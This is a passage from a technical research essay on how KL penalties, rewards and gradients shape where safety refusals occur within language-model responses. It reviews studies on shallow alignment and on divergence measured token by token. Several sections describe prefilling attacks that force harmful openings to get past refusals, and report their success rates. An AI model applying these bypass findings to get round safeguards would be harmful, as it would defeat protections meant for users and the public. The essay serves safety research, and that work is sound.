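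| Log-ratio | loss | zero | unstable in several runs |
| Corrected | reward | biased | partial or complete collapse |
| Corrected | loss | that of per-token KL in the opposite direction | stable |

Code that puts the log-ratio in the loss does not penalize divergence, even though it has a beta and reports a KL, because the derivative of the log-ratio is ω_t, which averages to zero.

GRPO popularized using the corrected estimate in the loss. The estimate's gradient comes entirely from the correction. Tang and Munos show this by multiplying the correction by a constant λ, which leaves the estimate's average unchanged but multiplies its gradient by λ. They also point out that the token-level version does not follow even a partial gradient of any sequence-level divergence, because it computes KL(π_ref ‖ π) at each token but samples the prefixes from π.

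Changing the direction of the KL penalty noticeably affects a refusal decided at one token. KL( π_ref ‖ π ) is infinite for a model that always refuses, because the reference model still sometimes complies. If the reference model refuses 1% of the time and beta is 0.109, the optimum is 89% refusal instead of 99%. However, GRPO also divides the reward term, but not the penalty, by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group of responses. Near 99% refusal, that standard deviation is about 0.1, which makes the reward about ten times as strong relative to the penalty. The two changes to the original objective nearly cancel in this example, and the model settles at about 98.9% refusal.

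### Which gradient works better

Shah and colleagues got better results with the log-ratio in the reward than with the corrected estimate in the loss. At a beta of 0.05, Qwen2.5-7B scored 6.2% higher on mathematics and 19.1% higher on science questions unlike its training data, in relative terms. For the Llama model, the gains were 15.9% and 3.7%. The log-ratio in the reward also did better when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on responses from older copies of the model.

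This conflicts with Zhang and Ba's advice to leave out later log-ratios when training on long reasoning. Their evidence is that GRPO averaged 31.2% on answering questions with a search engine, while WARP, which uses a sequence-level penalty, averaged 10.6%. This comparison cannot isolate the effect of the gradient, because the methods differ in more than the penalty. For example, WARP's reference model is a moving average of the model in training, while GRPO's is fixed. Response length might explain some of the disagreement. The sequence-level weight of an early token includes the random variation of every later log-ratio, and Shah and colleagues limited responses to 1,024 tokens in their main experiments.

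Tang and Munos ran the most direct test. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to match a 70-billion-parameter one on the smaller model's own responses, with no reward, so the only goal was to reduce sequence KL. The token-level loss with the corrected estimate made little progress. A token-level loss with the correct gradient for each token did better, and the sequence-level gradient did better still. The two models started far apart, as do a model that refuses and one that complies at the deciding token. But matching another model's mathematics involves changes throughout the response, so the advantage may not be the same size for refusals.

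### Moving references and response length

The KL penalty also depends on whether the reference model stays fixed. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* uses the supervised fine-tuned model as the reference in the first round and the previous round's checkpoint afterwards. Each round then adds 1/β to the log-odds of refusing. Two rounds at β = 0.218 raise the refusal rate from 1% to 50% and then to 99%, the same result as one round at β = 0.109. The rounds' KLs from their own references are 1.61 and 0.64 nats, a total of 2.25, but the final model is 4.50 nats from the original reference. Zhang and Ba's own method moves the reference model 1% of the way toward the trained model every ten steps. This limits recent change but sets no fixed budget for the distance from the original model.

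Some code also divides by the length of the response. If it divides only the KL, a 4.50-nat change at the first token averages 0.225 nats per token over a 20-token response and 0.015 over a 300-token response, so a model could lower its penalty by adding text that copies the reference model. But dividing by length does not favor early tokens within a response, because a nat at token 200 is divided by the same number as a nat at token 1.

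In their mathematics experiments, Zhang and Ba divide both the reward term and the KL term by the response's length. This preserves the balance between reward and penalty within a response, but gives tokens in short responses more influence on training. If refusals are 50 tokens long and compliant answers are 500, the first token of a sampled refusal has ten times the weight of the first token of a sampled compliant answer. Averaging over all the tokens in a batch removes this difference. Zhang and Ba do this for the search task, and Shah and colleagues do it in their mathematics runs.

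### DPO and its sum of log-ratios

DPO has no separate penalty during training. For each pair of answers, it adds up the log-ratios of the preferred answer, subtracts those of the rejected one, and multiplies the difference by beta to get m. The loss is −ln σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)).

Suppose the preferred answer opens with R and the rejected one with C, and training raises R from 1% to 99% while C falls from 99% to 1%. The two opening tokens alone then contribute a difference of 4.595 + 4.595 = 9.19 nats. At a beta of 0.109, this makes m equal to 1, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.31. Differences of 0.031 nats at each of 300 tokens would lower it by the same amount. A few tokens can therefore produce the whole reduction in loss, though the loss doesn't require this. Once they have, every other token has less influence, because the gradient for each token in the pair contains the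 same factor σ(−m), which has dropped from 0.50 to 0.27.

Unlike sequence KL, DPO gives the two-hundredth token of a harmful rejected answer as much weight as the first, even if the trained model almost never gets that far, because the rejected answer is fixed. This could in principle produce changes deeper into the response. But the loss only makes the next harmful token less likely, and does not specify a refusal as its replacement.

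Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, found that tokens contribute unevenly and that their ranking shifts during training. They replaced DPO's equal token weights with learned ones that average 1 over each response. In a separate run that tracked these weights, only a third of the tokens in the top fifth early on were still there at the end. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the method raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 40.8% to 50.6% in one setting, but lowered the score on MT-Bench, another test of general answers, from 8.2 to 6.9. Unequal token weights can evidently change what a model learns, though these experiments used general preferences and did not measure refusals.

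### Evidence on refusal depth

Nobody seems to have tested whether using sequence-level or token-level gradients, or dividing by length, changes how deep refusals go. The closest evidence is in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025), which measured per-token KL from the original model on harmful requests. DPO and NPO, a related method that learns only from rejected answers, mainly changed the first few tokens. Supervised fine-tuning with augmented data produced larger changes, spread more evenly across positions. Both the training data and the objective differed, so the added examples may be responsible for the deeper changes.

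Reinforcement learning can also produce deep changes. *SAVeR²* (2026) trained reasoning models for safety with rewards that a program can check. It reports that per-token KL from the base model stayed high through the reasoning and the final answer on safety prompts, but was low on general prompts. This measurement does not separate the effect of the penalty from that of the reward or the reasoning format.

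Lyu and colleagues give a reason to expect the form of the objective to matter little. They argue that learning concentrates on early tokens under several alignment objectives, not only supervised fine-tuning, because the gradients all break down into similar token-level terms. If that effect dominates, changing the penalty's gradient would leave refusals shallow. A test based on the two-opening example could show otherwise. It would train the same model with each gradient, give full reward for late refusals, and compare how often each version refuses immediately.

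## Measured concentration and its other explanations

The most detailed measurements, which come from mathematics rather than safety, show changes concentrated on early tokens in a model trained with no KL penalty. If the penalty causes this concentration, training without it should spread the changes further into the response. Other features of training could produce the same pattern, and what would remove it depends on which feature is responsible.

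### Where training changes a mathematics model

*Sparse but Critical* (ICLR 2026) compares the pretrained model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning. One was trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that has no KL penalty. The other came from the SimpleRL project and was trained with GRPO itself, which usually includes a KL penalty. For each problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the team sampled 32 responses from the trained model and computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the trained and base models' next-token distributions at each token.

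More than 83% of positions had almost no divergence under DAPO, and more than 98% under SimpleRL. In both cases, average divergence was highest near the start of the response, fell through the middle and rose slightly at the end. The team links the early peak to choosing an overall approach, and the late rise to formatting the answer and stopping. Individual responses were less regular, with large divergences scattered throughout. Qwen3-8B trained with DAPO and Mistral-Small-24B trained with SimpleRL's method gave similar results.

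So changes can be sparse, and can peak at the start, without a KL penalty. But a small share of a long response is still a lot of tokens. The DAPO figures from the study's token-swapping experiment imply responses of roughly 3,600 tokens, 17% of which is about 600. Safety training, by comparison, may need to change only a handful of words to produce a refusal.

The team also fine-tuned the same base model on 42,000 examples distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from another company. Supervised training changed far more positions than DAPO did, and divergence stayed higher throughout the response, though it was still highest near the start. The early peak therefore occurs under both kinds of training, but the sparseness seems specific to reinforcement learning. Part of the difference may come from the examples, since imitating another model's style requires changing many tokens unrelated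 to getting the answer right.

### Swapping tokens between models

Large divergence at a token does not prove that the token matters. To test whether such tokens matter, the team let the base model write a response but took the next token from the trained model wherever the two diverged by more than a set threshold. They also did the reverse, putting the base model's tokens into the trained model's responses. The table gives the results for AIME 2024. Its token counts exclude swaps in which both models chose the same token.

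| Model writing most of the response | Source of the swapped tokens | Tokens swapped per response | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | above 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | below 8.3% |
| Base | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | above 44% |
| DAPO | Base | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | below 8.5% |

A few percent of the tokens account for nearly the whole difference in accuracy. Some of this follows from the design, because two models that agree at all the remaining tokens must produce similar responses. The study proves that if the swaps cover every position where the per-token KL exceeds ε, the mixed model's sequence KL from the model supplying the tokens is at most ε times the average number of unswapped positions. This bound is loose. With ε at 0.01 and 1,000 unswapped positions, it allows 10 nats, which is more than enough for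 a complete change of behavior, so the bound does not guarantee the accuracy result found in the experiments.

Accuracy rose gradually as the team allowed more swaps. The first few helped, but no single swap or small group of early swaps produced the full gain. In mathematics, then, both the deciding tokens and the divergence are spread along the response. This fits the token-level formula for the optimal model, which puts divergence wherever a token changes the soft value. Because of this spread, the study cannot show what unpenalized training does to later tokens when the opening has already determined the reward, as it may for a refusal.

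The individual changes were mostly modest. At positions with a Jensen–Shannon divergence above 0.1, the trained model's preferred token was already among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time under DAPO and more than 90% under SimpleRL. Only about 5% of DAPO's preferred tokens at these positions had a base probability below 1%. Such changes need little KL, since raising a token's probability from 30% to 90% takes 0.79 nats, compared with 3.82 for raising it from 1% to 90%. DAPO's changes were mostly of the smaller kind even though it has no KL penalty to favor them.

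### Clipping and the choice of measure

DAPO and SimpleRL differ in much more than the penalty, so the gap between 83% and 98% does not measure the penalty's effect. DAPO also discards problems that the model always or never solves, averages its loss differently and allows larger increases in a token's probability. It produced a much better mathematics model, which may have had to change more.

DAPO and GRPO both use clipping, which stops pushing a token's probability once it has moved a certain proportion from its value when the model wrote the response. In a cleaner comparison, the team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B twice with DAPO and no KL penalty, changing only the upper limit on increases, from 28% in one run to 20% in the other. The run with the 20% limit changed fewer positions, but it changed the most affected ones more and had a higher average divergence at the start of the response.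 So how strongly changes gather at the start can depend on a training setting unrelated to the distance from a reference model.

Clipping limits how fast a model changes but does not set a KL budget. If each round could multiply a token's probability by at most 1.2, raising it from 1% to 99% would take 26 rounds, compared with 19 at a limit of 1.28. The model could reach the same probability under either limit, but the lower limit gives other changes more time to compete.

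Jensen–Shannon divergence also makes it hard to convert these results into shares of a KL budget. It cannot exceed ln 2 (0.693), so it compresses large changes. Raising a token's probability from 1% to 99% gives a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.64 and a KL of 4.50 nats, while raising it from one in a million to 99% gives 0.67 and 13.6 nats. For small changes, Jensen–Shannon divergence is about a quarter of the KL. A value of 0.001 would look like zero on most plots, but at each of 3,000 positions it would correspond to a total KL of about 12 nats.

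The main figures also include only the most probable tokens at each position, up to a combined probability of 70%, to match the way the team sampled responses. If training raises a token's probability from 75% to 99%, that token is the only one kept for both models, and the measured divergence is zero instead of 0.24 nats of KL. The team repeated the measurement with estimates of the full distributions and again found that most positions had hardly changed, so the truncation does not create the sparseness.

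### Safety measurements on a model's own text

Two papers from 2026 measure divergence on a model's own responses to harmful requests. Both study on-policy self-distillation, in which the teacher is a copy of the student that is given an extra safety instruction. The student writes its responses without that instruction.

In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) call their version OPSA. They took 500 harmful responses that Qwen3-0.6B had written before this training and measured the divergence at each token between the safety-instructed teacher and three students: the untrained model, one trained with OPSA, and one trained by supervised learning on safe responses that the model had written itself. Their measure was a symmetric KL, which combines the KL in both directions. For the untrained student, divergence peaked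 within the first 10 tokens and faded after about 30. It was large at words that begin a compliant answer, such as "Here", "Sure" and "Certainly", and at formatting marks that open a structured document.

The result for the untrained student is the most informative about causes. The teacher and the student have identical weights and differ only in their instructions. No optimizer has acted and no penalty applies, yet the difference between them already concentrates at the start. A safety method that aims to reproduce the teacher's behavior would therefore make most of its changes there, whatever it charged for divergence. (Qwen3-0.6B has already been through general post-training, so the result may not carry over to a purely pretrained model.)

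The curves for the trained students are harder to interpret. The student trained by supervised learning stayed further from the teacher than the OPSA student did, including in the opening tokens. But the curves measure each student's remaining distance from the teacher, not how far it has moved from the original model, and they were measured on text that the trained students would not write.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EOPSA*, compared a student with a refusal-instructed teacher on the student's own responses. About 8% of the tokens carried more than 80% of the KL, but many of these tokens had little to do with safety. When Liu and colleagues sorted them by the tokens that the two models preferred, 71% fell into categories such as punctuation, function words and changes of task-related wording, which held 51.7% of the KL in this 8%. By that count, tokens related to refusal or risk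 made up about 2% of the response and carried roughly 39% of its total KL.

This is concentration by token, which does not imply that the important tokens come first. Liu and colleagues also report an effect that depends on position. They had the teacher finish harmful responses that the student had started, and the share of finished responses that were safe fell steeply as the student's part grew longer. So even a model with explicit instructions to refuse tends to follow harmful text once there is enough of it. This tendency would make the teacher and student more alike at later tokens, and could explain some of the decline that Fu and colleagues observed.

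Both papers compare a student with an instructed teacher, whereas a KL budget limits how far a trained model moves from its own starting point. A safety counterpart to the mathematics study would compare the safety-trained model with its reference model at each token of the trained model's own responses. Qi and colleagues' plot instead used another model's harmful answers. *SAVeR²*, the safety training with checkable rewards described earlier, kept per-token KL high throughout its responses to safety prompts, which is some evidence that KL does not always concentrate in the early tokens.

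Shallow safety does not seem to need a penalty either. Peng and colleagues trained models using ordinary reinforcement learning without a KL term, and the models were still sometimes unsafe after an unsafe start. This result concerns behavior, not divergence, but it counts against the idea that the penalty alone is responsible.

### A model that already predicts the rest of the refusal

Lyu and colleagues attribute the concentration to how models learn. They argue that once a refusal has begun, the base model already predicts its remaining words well, so training has little to correct there. This assumption resembles premise 3, but their conclusion concerns the size of the gradient and doesn't involve a penalty on divergence.

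Their theorem assumes a property they call autoregressive consistency, which means that after some position in the training responses, the base model gives every next token a probability above 1 − ε, where ε is small.

1. A network produces a raw score, or logit, for each token, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. When one token already has nearly all the probability, small changes in the scores hardly affect the result. Lyu and colleagues prove that the matrix of these sensitivities has a norm below √(2ε).
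2. If changing the parameters can change the scores only at a limited rate C, the gradient of the next-token distribution at a late position is below C√(2ε).
3. In supervised fine-tuning, the contribution of each late token to the gradient is then below C√(2ε)/(1 − ε). A similar bound holds for DPO, which needs the assumption for both the refusal and the harmful answer.
4. Each update can make the model slightly less certain about late tokens. If the updates are small enough in total, the late probabilities stay close to the base model's, and the bound continues to hold throughout training.

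The theorem implies that training changes the opening and leaves the later distributions almost unchanged, even without a KL penalty. It covers only supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and it assumes that training succeeds at the opening.

The measured probabilities of later tokens averaged only around 0.5, well short of the assumption. At ε = 0.5, the bound in the first step is 1. Two equally likely tokens give a norm of only 0.5, so the bound no longer distinguishes a nearly certain token from an uncertain one.

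The gradient of the supervised loss shows the gap more directly. For each training example, the push on the written token's score is one minus that token's probability, which is 0.99 for a token at 1%, 0.5 for a token at 50% and 0.01 for a token at 99%. At the measured probabilities, a late token therefore gets about half the push of a very unlikely opening token. Since a typical refusal has many more late tokens than early ones, divergence would concentrate on the early tokens only if the late pushes cancelled out.

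The pushes cancel if the base model's distribution matches the training data's. Suppose a refusal can continue in twenty ways, and both the data and the model give each a probability of 5%. Each example pushes its continuation up with a force of 0.95, but the pushes average to zero over the dataset. Like the KL argument, this version requires the model to have the right proportions, not to be nearly certain of one continuation.

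An average probability of 0.5 does not show whether the base model's next-token proportions match those in the data. The refusals in this dataset came from Llama-2-7B-Chat, which words its refusals very uniformly. If the chat model gives a certain token a probability of 95% and the base model gives it 50%, the KL of the data from the base model is 0.49 nats at that token, and supervised training will push it toward zero. Across 100 such tokens, the total would be 49 nats, far more than the switch to refusing requires. Deciding between these cases would require comparing the two models' full next-token distributions along the refusals, or measuring the gradients.

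The theorem's limit on training is also strict. Suppose the base model starts with late probabilities of 99%, so ε is 0.01, and we tolerate a change of 0.1 in the late distributions. The permitted updates are then so small in total that an opening token could rise from 1% to 99% only if the scores at the opening were at least six times as sensitive to the parameters as the bound C for late scores allows. That could be true of a real network, but the theorem proves only that late distributions change little in a short enough run, not that the opening can change completely in the same run.

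### Gradients that weaken with position

Bach and colleagues also explain shallow alignment by weak gradients at later tokens, but they attribute the weakness to position itself. They argue that later predictions depend on a longer context, which dilutes the gradient as it passes through the attention layers. They also argue that early tokens affect every later prediction, so the parameters behind them receive gradient from many terms of the loss, while a late token contributes only its own term.

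Both reasons are open to doubt. A transformer's prediction at token 200 passes through the same number of layers as its prediction at token 1, and attention connects distant tokens directly. The network also uses the same weights at every position, so none are specific to the opening. Early positions do receive gradient from later losses, but this changes how the network represents the early text for later use and doesn't necessarily strengthen the training signal on the choice of the first word.

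Their experiments measure divergence and behavior rather than gradient size. They compared Llama-3.1-8B with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on requests from HEx-PHI, after adding openings designed to get past a refusal. They report that the KL of the aligned model from the base model fell from about 1.8 nats at the start to 0.5 by around the twentieth token. The two models come from different Llama releases, so safety training may not account for all of the difference. Even 0.5 nats per token adds up to a substantial divergence over a long response.

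Bach and colleagues also counted "base-favored" tokens, which the base model gives more probability than the aligned model does. Early positions had about 45 of these on harmful prompts and 30 on benign ones, and later positions had 35 and 25. The most frequent were end markers, line breaks and punctuation. They interpreted these tokens as signs of unfinished safety training. But any two different distributions must have some, because raising one token's probability lowers another's, so even a model whose safety training had succeeded completely would have them.

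Changing these tokens nevertheless had a large effect on behavior. While Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was writing, Bach and colleagues lowered the scores of base-favored tokens in proportion to the difference between the two models' scores. Attacks that force a harmful four-token opening then succeeded 0.2% of the time, down from 47.5%, and results on most tests of general ability changed little. The KL from the base model rose to 6–10 nats per token.

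They then trained a similar correction into the models by penalizing the scores of 100 base-favored tokens on harmful examples and training each model to imitate an exaggerated version of its own aligned behavior. With longer forced openings, attack success fell from 90.1% to 14.8% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 96.1% to 16.4% for Qwen-3-8B-Instruct. It fell less for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, from 85.9% to 44.3%.

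These results show that models can learn to behave more safely at later tokens when training targets this directly, but not that weak gradients caused the original problem. One would expect the same improvement if ordinary training lacked examples of late refusals or didn't reward them. The mathematics study is also hard to reconcile with the positional explanation, because DAPO produced large changes deep in responses of thousands of tokens, and average divergence rose again at the end.

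### Staying close without a penalty

*RL's Razor* offers a reason why reinforcement learning might keep divergence low even when the objective doesn't penalize it. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, both by supervised fine-tuning and by GRPO without a KL penalty. The reward depended only on whether an answer succeeded. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared those that did equally well on the new task. Reinforcement learning moved the models less from their starting point than supervised fine-tuning did, and left their performance on other tasks almost unchanged.

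The explanation is that reinforcement learning can only shift probability among responses the model already produces. Shenfeld and colleagues checked this by comparing four kinds of algorithm, which differed in whether they learned from the model's own samples and whether they made bad responses less likely. The methods that learned from the model's own samples changed the model less.

A small experiment separated the choice of solution from the choice of algorithm. Researchers trained a network to classify images of digits as even or odd, and any digit of the right parity counted as a correct answer, so many solutions were equally good. Reinforcement learning ended closer to the original network than supervised training on an arbitrary set of correct labels. But when the researchers calculated the correct labels that required the least KL and trained on those, supervised learning preserved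 an earlier skill even better than reinforcement learning did. How well the skill survives therefore depends on the model's final distribution rather than on the algorithm, and reinforcement learning tends to find a distribution close to the original.

For refusals, this suggests that a model trained on its own samples would mostly keep the reference model's way of continuing a refusal, with or without a KL penalty. But the paper measures total KL, not where in the response it occurs, and none of its tasks involves safety. It also defines KL with the original model first, while the RLHF penalty puts the original model second.

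Staying close to the reference model is also different from finding the least-KL solution. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy gradient methods converge to that solution in a simplified setting, but the result depends on how the model can change. The earlier reference model has a 1% chance of refusing at token 1 and, if it continues, a 1% chance at token 50. In one case, training keeps only the refusals from a large sample and teaches the model to imitate them exactly. About half of them begin at each token, so the trained model always refuses and has a KL of 3.92 nats, the minimum for a model that always refuses, even though training used no KL penalty.

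Suppose instead that training follows the exact gradient of the average reward, again with no penalty, and can adjust the log-odds of the two choices separately. The two gradients start equal and stay equal, so both probabilities rise together. When each reaches 90%, the model refuses 99% of the time, and 91% of its refusals begin at token 1, because the model doesn't reach the later choice if it has already refused. Its sequence KL is 4.20 nats. The least-KL model with the same refusal rate has a sequence KL of 3.82 nats and starts only half of its refusals at token 1.

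In this example, training without the KL penalty concentrates refusals at the opening, and adding the penalty would move some of them to token 50. The causal reading predicts the opposite, at least for where the refusals occur. A penalty could still suppress incidental changes at later tokens, such as those caused by shared weights, but that is a smaller role than making the refusals come early.

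### What each explanation predicts

More than one of these explanations could be true, and ordinary safety training does little to distinguish them because the same checkpoint usually serves as both the starting point of training and the reference model for the penalty. An experiment could separate these roles by starting from the usual checkpoint but penalizing divergence from a different model that often begins a harmful response and then refuses. If the penalty affects where refusals appear, this should produce more late refusals, provided they earn reward. If the cause is the starting model or its samples, changing the reference model should have much less effect.

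A second experiment could add a reward for a late choice, such as whether to offer a safe alternative about 200 tokens into a refusal. Most of the explanations are consistent with training changing that choice, but only the positional one predicts that the model will learn it more slowly than an equally rewarded and equally common choice at token 1.

The table also includes Young's zero-gradient result, under which tokens after the harm horizon receive no safety signal.

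| Explanation of early concentration | If training drops the KL penalty | If the reward depends on a choice at token 200 | If the penalty uses a reference model that often refuses late, with the same starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The KL penalty discourages later changes | Changes spread to later tokens that do not affect the reward | Divergence appears at token 200 | Late refusals become more common |
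| The opening settles the reward (Young) | Later tokens still receive no systematic push | Divergence appears at token 200 | Little change while the opening still settles the reward |
| The starting model already predicts later refusal tokens (Lyu and colleagues) | Concentration remains | Divergence appears if the starting model does not already make the rewarded choice | Little change, because the starting model is the same |
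| Gradients weaken with position (Bach and colleagues) | Concentration remains | The model learns the choice more slowly than one at token 1 | Little change |
| The model learns from its own samples (Shenfeld and colleagues) | Total divergence stays low | Divergence appears if the starting model sometimes makes the rewarded choice | Little change unless the penalty makes late refusals common enough to sample |

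## Where the argument predicts refusals will appear

One of the argument's predictions about where in a response refusals should appear comes from the KL penalty, but most come from the reward. They all describe the optimal model for a given reward, reference model and beta, so a trained model can depart from them if its reward differs from the one we assume or if training stops short of the optimum.

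### When every refusal earns the same reward

If all refusals earn the same reward, the reweighting does not change their relative probabilities, so each position and wording is as common among the optimal model's refusals as among the reference model's. If 30% of the reference model's refusals begin with "I'm sorry", 30% of the optimal model's do too.

In the two-fork example, the reference model has a 1% chance of refusing at token 1 and another 1% chance at token 50. At a beta of 0.109, the optimal model refuses at token 1 in 50% of responses, refuses at token 50 in 49.5%, and complies in the remaining 0.5%.

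This prediction comes from the KL penalty. The reward is the same for early and late refusals, so without the penalty any mixture of them would be equally good. The prediction also depends on the penalty weighting a nat equally at every position. If a nat at token 50 were weighted twice as heavily as one at token 1, a model that always refused at the lowest possible penalty would start 99% of its refusals at token 1. If a nat at token 50 were weighted half as heavily, the model would start only 9% of its refusals at token 1.

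Best-of-n sampling matches the prediction without any training. If a refusal scores 1 and anything else scores 0, the best of n responses is a random pick from the refusals in the sample, so early and late refusals keep their original proportions. In the two-fork example, about 230 samples are enough to refuse 99% of the time.

Real reward models give refusals different scores and may not always prefer them. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space*, applied best-of-n to 520 harmful requests with a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B. Taking the best of 32 responses lowered the share of harmful responses from 66% to 44%, but taking the best of 64 did not lower it further. Either the model almost never answered the remaining requests safely, or the reward model sometimes preferred a harmful answer. They also forced responses to 50 of the requests to open with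 harmful text. Best-of-n failed more often as the forced text grew longer, even with a safety-trained Llama model. That fits the prediction, because best-of-n can only select late refusals that the model already writes.

For models trained by reinforcement learning, there is little evidence either way, because supervised fine-tuning may already have taught them their stock refusal openings.

One could test this directly by collecting many refusals from the checkpoint where reinforcement learning begins and recording how each one opens and at which token it starts. If training rewards every refusal equally, the proportion of refusals with each opening and starting position should stay the same. If most refusals moved to the first token, the trained model would be far from the optimum, and something other than the KL penalty would be determining where it refuses.

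### When late refusals earn less

A reward model that scores the whole response may deduct reward for harmful text before a refusal, in which case refusals should move earlier in the response. The ratio of early to late refusals in the optimal model is the reference model's ratio multiplied by exp(Δ/β), where Δ is the reward a late refusal loses. The table applies this formula to the two-fork example with β = 0.109.

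| Reward for refusing at token 50 | Refuses at token 1 | Refuses at token 50 | KL at token 1 (nats) | KL at token 50 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 49.5% | 1.61 | 2.25 |
| 0.9 | 71.2% | 28.1% | 2.68 | 1.26 |
| 0.75 | 90.1% | 9.0% | 3.83 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 98.0% | 1.0% | 4.42 | 0.03 |

If refusing late loses a tenth of the reward, early refusals are already two and a half times as common as late ones. If it loses half, nearly all refusals begin at token 1, and nearly all the divergence occurs there.

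This prediction comes from the reward, and beta sets its strength. The KL penalty works slightly against it, since total KL rises from 3.87 nats in the top row to 4.45 in the bottom row. The increase occurs because the model gives up the late refusals that the reference model would have produced.

At a low beta, even a tiny reward deduction for late refusals strongly favors early ones. *SAVeR²* used a beta of 0.001 for its smaller models. At that value, a deduction of 0.01 would multiply the ratio of early to late refusals by about 22,000, although GRPO's rescaling of rewards changes the exact figure. Refusals can therefore keep their original positions only if the reward model scores early and late ones almost identically.

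Developers use rewards that could have this effect. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the safety training that OpenAI used for GPT-5. A grader gives each response a safety score between 0 and 1, with 0 for a severe or definite violation of the safety policy and intermediate values for minor or borderline ones. A response that gave working instructions and then apologized would presumably score close to 0. But the paper does not compare early and late refusals.

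Chat models almost never refuse late. This is consistent with the prediction, but it could also be because they had too few late refusals to learn from. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could start from a model that often refuses late and train two copies. One would earn full reward for late refusals, and the other would lose reward for the harmful text before them. If both copies ended with the same share of late refusals, the prediction would be wrong.

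### When the reward depends on the whole answer

A refusal reward can depend on one early choice, but other safety rewards depend on choices throughout the response, and for those the divergence should be spread across the response. Suppose an answer to a borderline question has ten places where it could include a dangerous detail, and the reference model independently leaves the detail out 70% of the time at each place. If a single dangerous detail loses the whole reward, only 2.8% of the reference model's answers get any reward.

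A model that always left these details out but otherwise copied the reference model would need ln(1/0.7) = 0.36 nats at each place, or 3.57 nats in total. That is less than the 4.61 nats needed to always refuse from a starting rate of 1%, but the divergence is spread along the whole response. The KL sum neither favors nor discourages this spread, so the prediction again comes from the reward, which determines which tokens can change the soft value.

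OpenAI's safe-completion training uses a reward of this kind, multiplying the safety score by a helpfulness score, also between 0 and 1. An answer can score well on helpfulness by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal well and offering useful alternatives. A bare refusal therefore gets little reward even though it is safe, and a harmful answer gets none, however helpful.

For example, suppose a bare refusal gets a reward of 0.3 and a refusal with good alternatives gets 0.8, and the reference model offers good alternatives in 20% of its refusals. At a beta of 0.109, the optimal model offers them in 96% of its refusals. This adds 1.39 nats of divergence per refusal, at the point where the response turns to the alternatives.

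Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training, where one was rewarded for safe completions and the other for refusing correctly. On malicious requests, the safe-completion model's safe responses scored more than a point higher on a four-point helpfulness scale. External reviewers judged 90% of its responses safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model, and rated a third fewer of its responses clearly unsafe. An automated grader found its unsafe responses less severe on average.

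So the content of responses changed well beyond the opening words, but the divergence from the reference model may still be confined to them. A model might diverge only in choosing an opening that leads to safe, general advice, and then give that advice as the reference model would. Much of the change may also have happened before reinforcement learning, because safe-completion training begins with supervised fine-tuning on direct answers, limited answers and refusals with alternatives.

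Nobody seems to have published per-token KL for a safe-completion model. The controlled pair would suit this measurement well. Researchers could compare each model with its own reference model on responses the trained model wrote. The argument predicts that the safe-completion model will have a larger share of its sequence KL after the opening than the other model. If the two shares were equal, the prediction would fail for this reward.

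One published measurement does show KL spread across a whole response, but it comes from an unusual method. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues tried to sample from the optimal model for the standard RLHF objective without training a network. They started with the reference model's scores for every token at every position of a response, then adjusted all positions together using gradients from the reward model and the reference model. On one harmful request, the KL between the adjusted and initial distributions ended at around 5 nats for most positions and close to 8 for the last ones.

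These values would add up to some 250 nats over about 50 positions, far more than a refusal requires, but they are not terms of the chain rule, which compares two models' next-token distributions after the same prefix. The method also stops before it has converged. Without the reward model, an exact sampler would reproduce the reference model's behavior, yet the share of harmful responses on a larger test fell from 66% to 31% in that version. The spread therefore seems to come from the sampling method, so it is weak evidence about the optimal model.

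### When the model reasons before it answers

GPT-5 is also a reasoning model. If a model's reasoning determines whether it will refuse in its answer, the optimal model should diverge from the reference model in the reasoning and match it in the answer. If the reference model's answers often contradict its reasoning, the optimal model should instead diverge where the answer begins.

Two hypothetical reference models each refuse a harmful request 24% of the time. The consistent model's reasoning ends in a decision to refuse 24% of the time, and its answers always match its decisions. The inconsistent model's reasoning ends in a decision to refuse 80% of the time, but only 30% of the answers after that decision are refusals, and it never refuses without one. Always refusing takes 1.43 nats of KL divergence from either model. All of this falls in the reasoning for the consistent model, while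 for the inconsistent model only 0.22 nats fall there and 1.20 fall at the start of the answer.

The KL sum is the same for both models, so it cannot be used to predict where refusals will appear. Their position depends on the reward and on how closely the reference model's answers follow its reasoning.

In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) found models that resemble the inconsistent one. They trained a linear probe (a simple classifier that takes a network's internal activations as input) to estimate the probability of refusal at each token. In several poorly aligned models, this estimate rose as the model reasoned about a harmful request and leveled off about as high as in well-aligned models. It then dropped sharply over the last few tokens before the answer. Well-aligned models showed little or no drop.

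When Yin and colleagues cut the reasoning short and made the model answer at once, the drop was smaller and the model refused more often. They also selected safety training examples by the size of the drop. Training on the selected examples, fewer than 2% of the total, improved safety about as much as training on all of them.

The sharp average drop suggests that the probe overestimated the chance of refusal earlier in the reasoning, because an accurate estimate, like Young's predicted harm, cannot fall on average over a model's own responses. The probe may have partly learned to recognize harmful requests, since its refusal examples came from a set of harmful requests and its normal examples came from ordinary conversations. The drop doesn't prove that those last tokens decide the outcome, and the probe does not measure KL.

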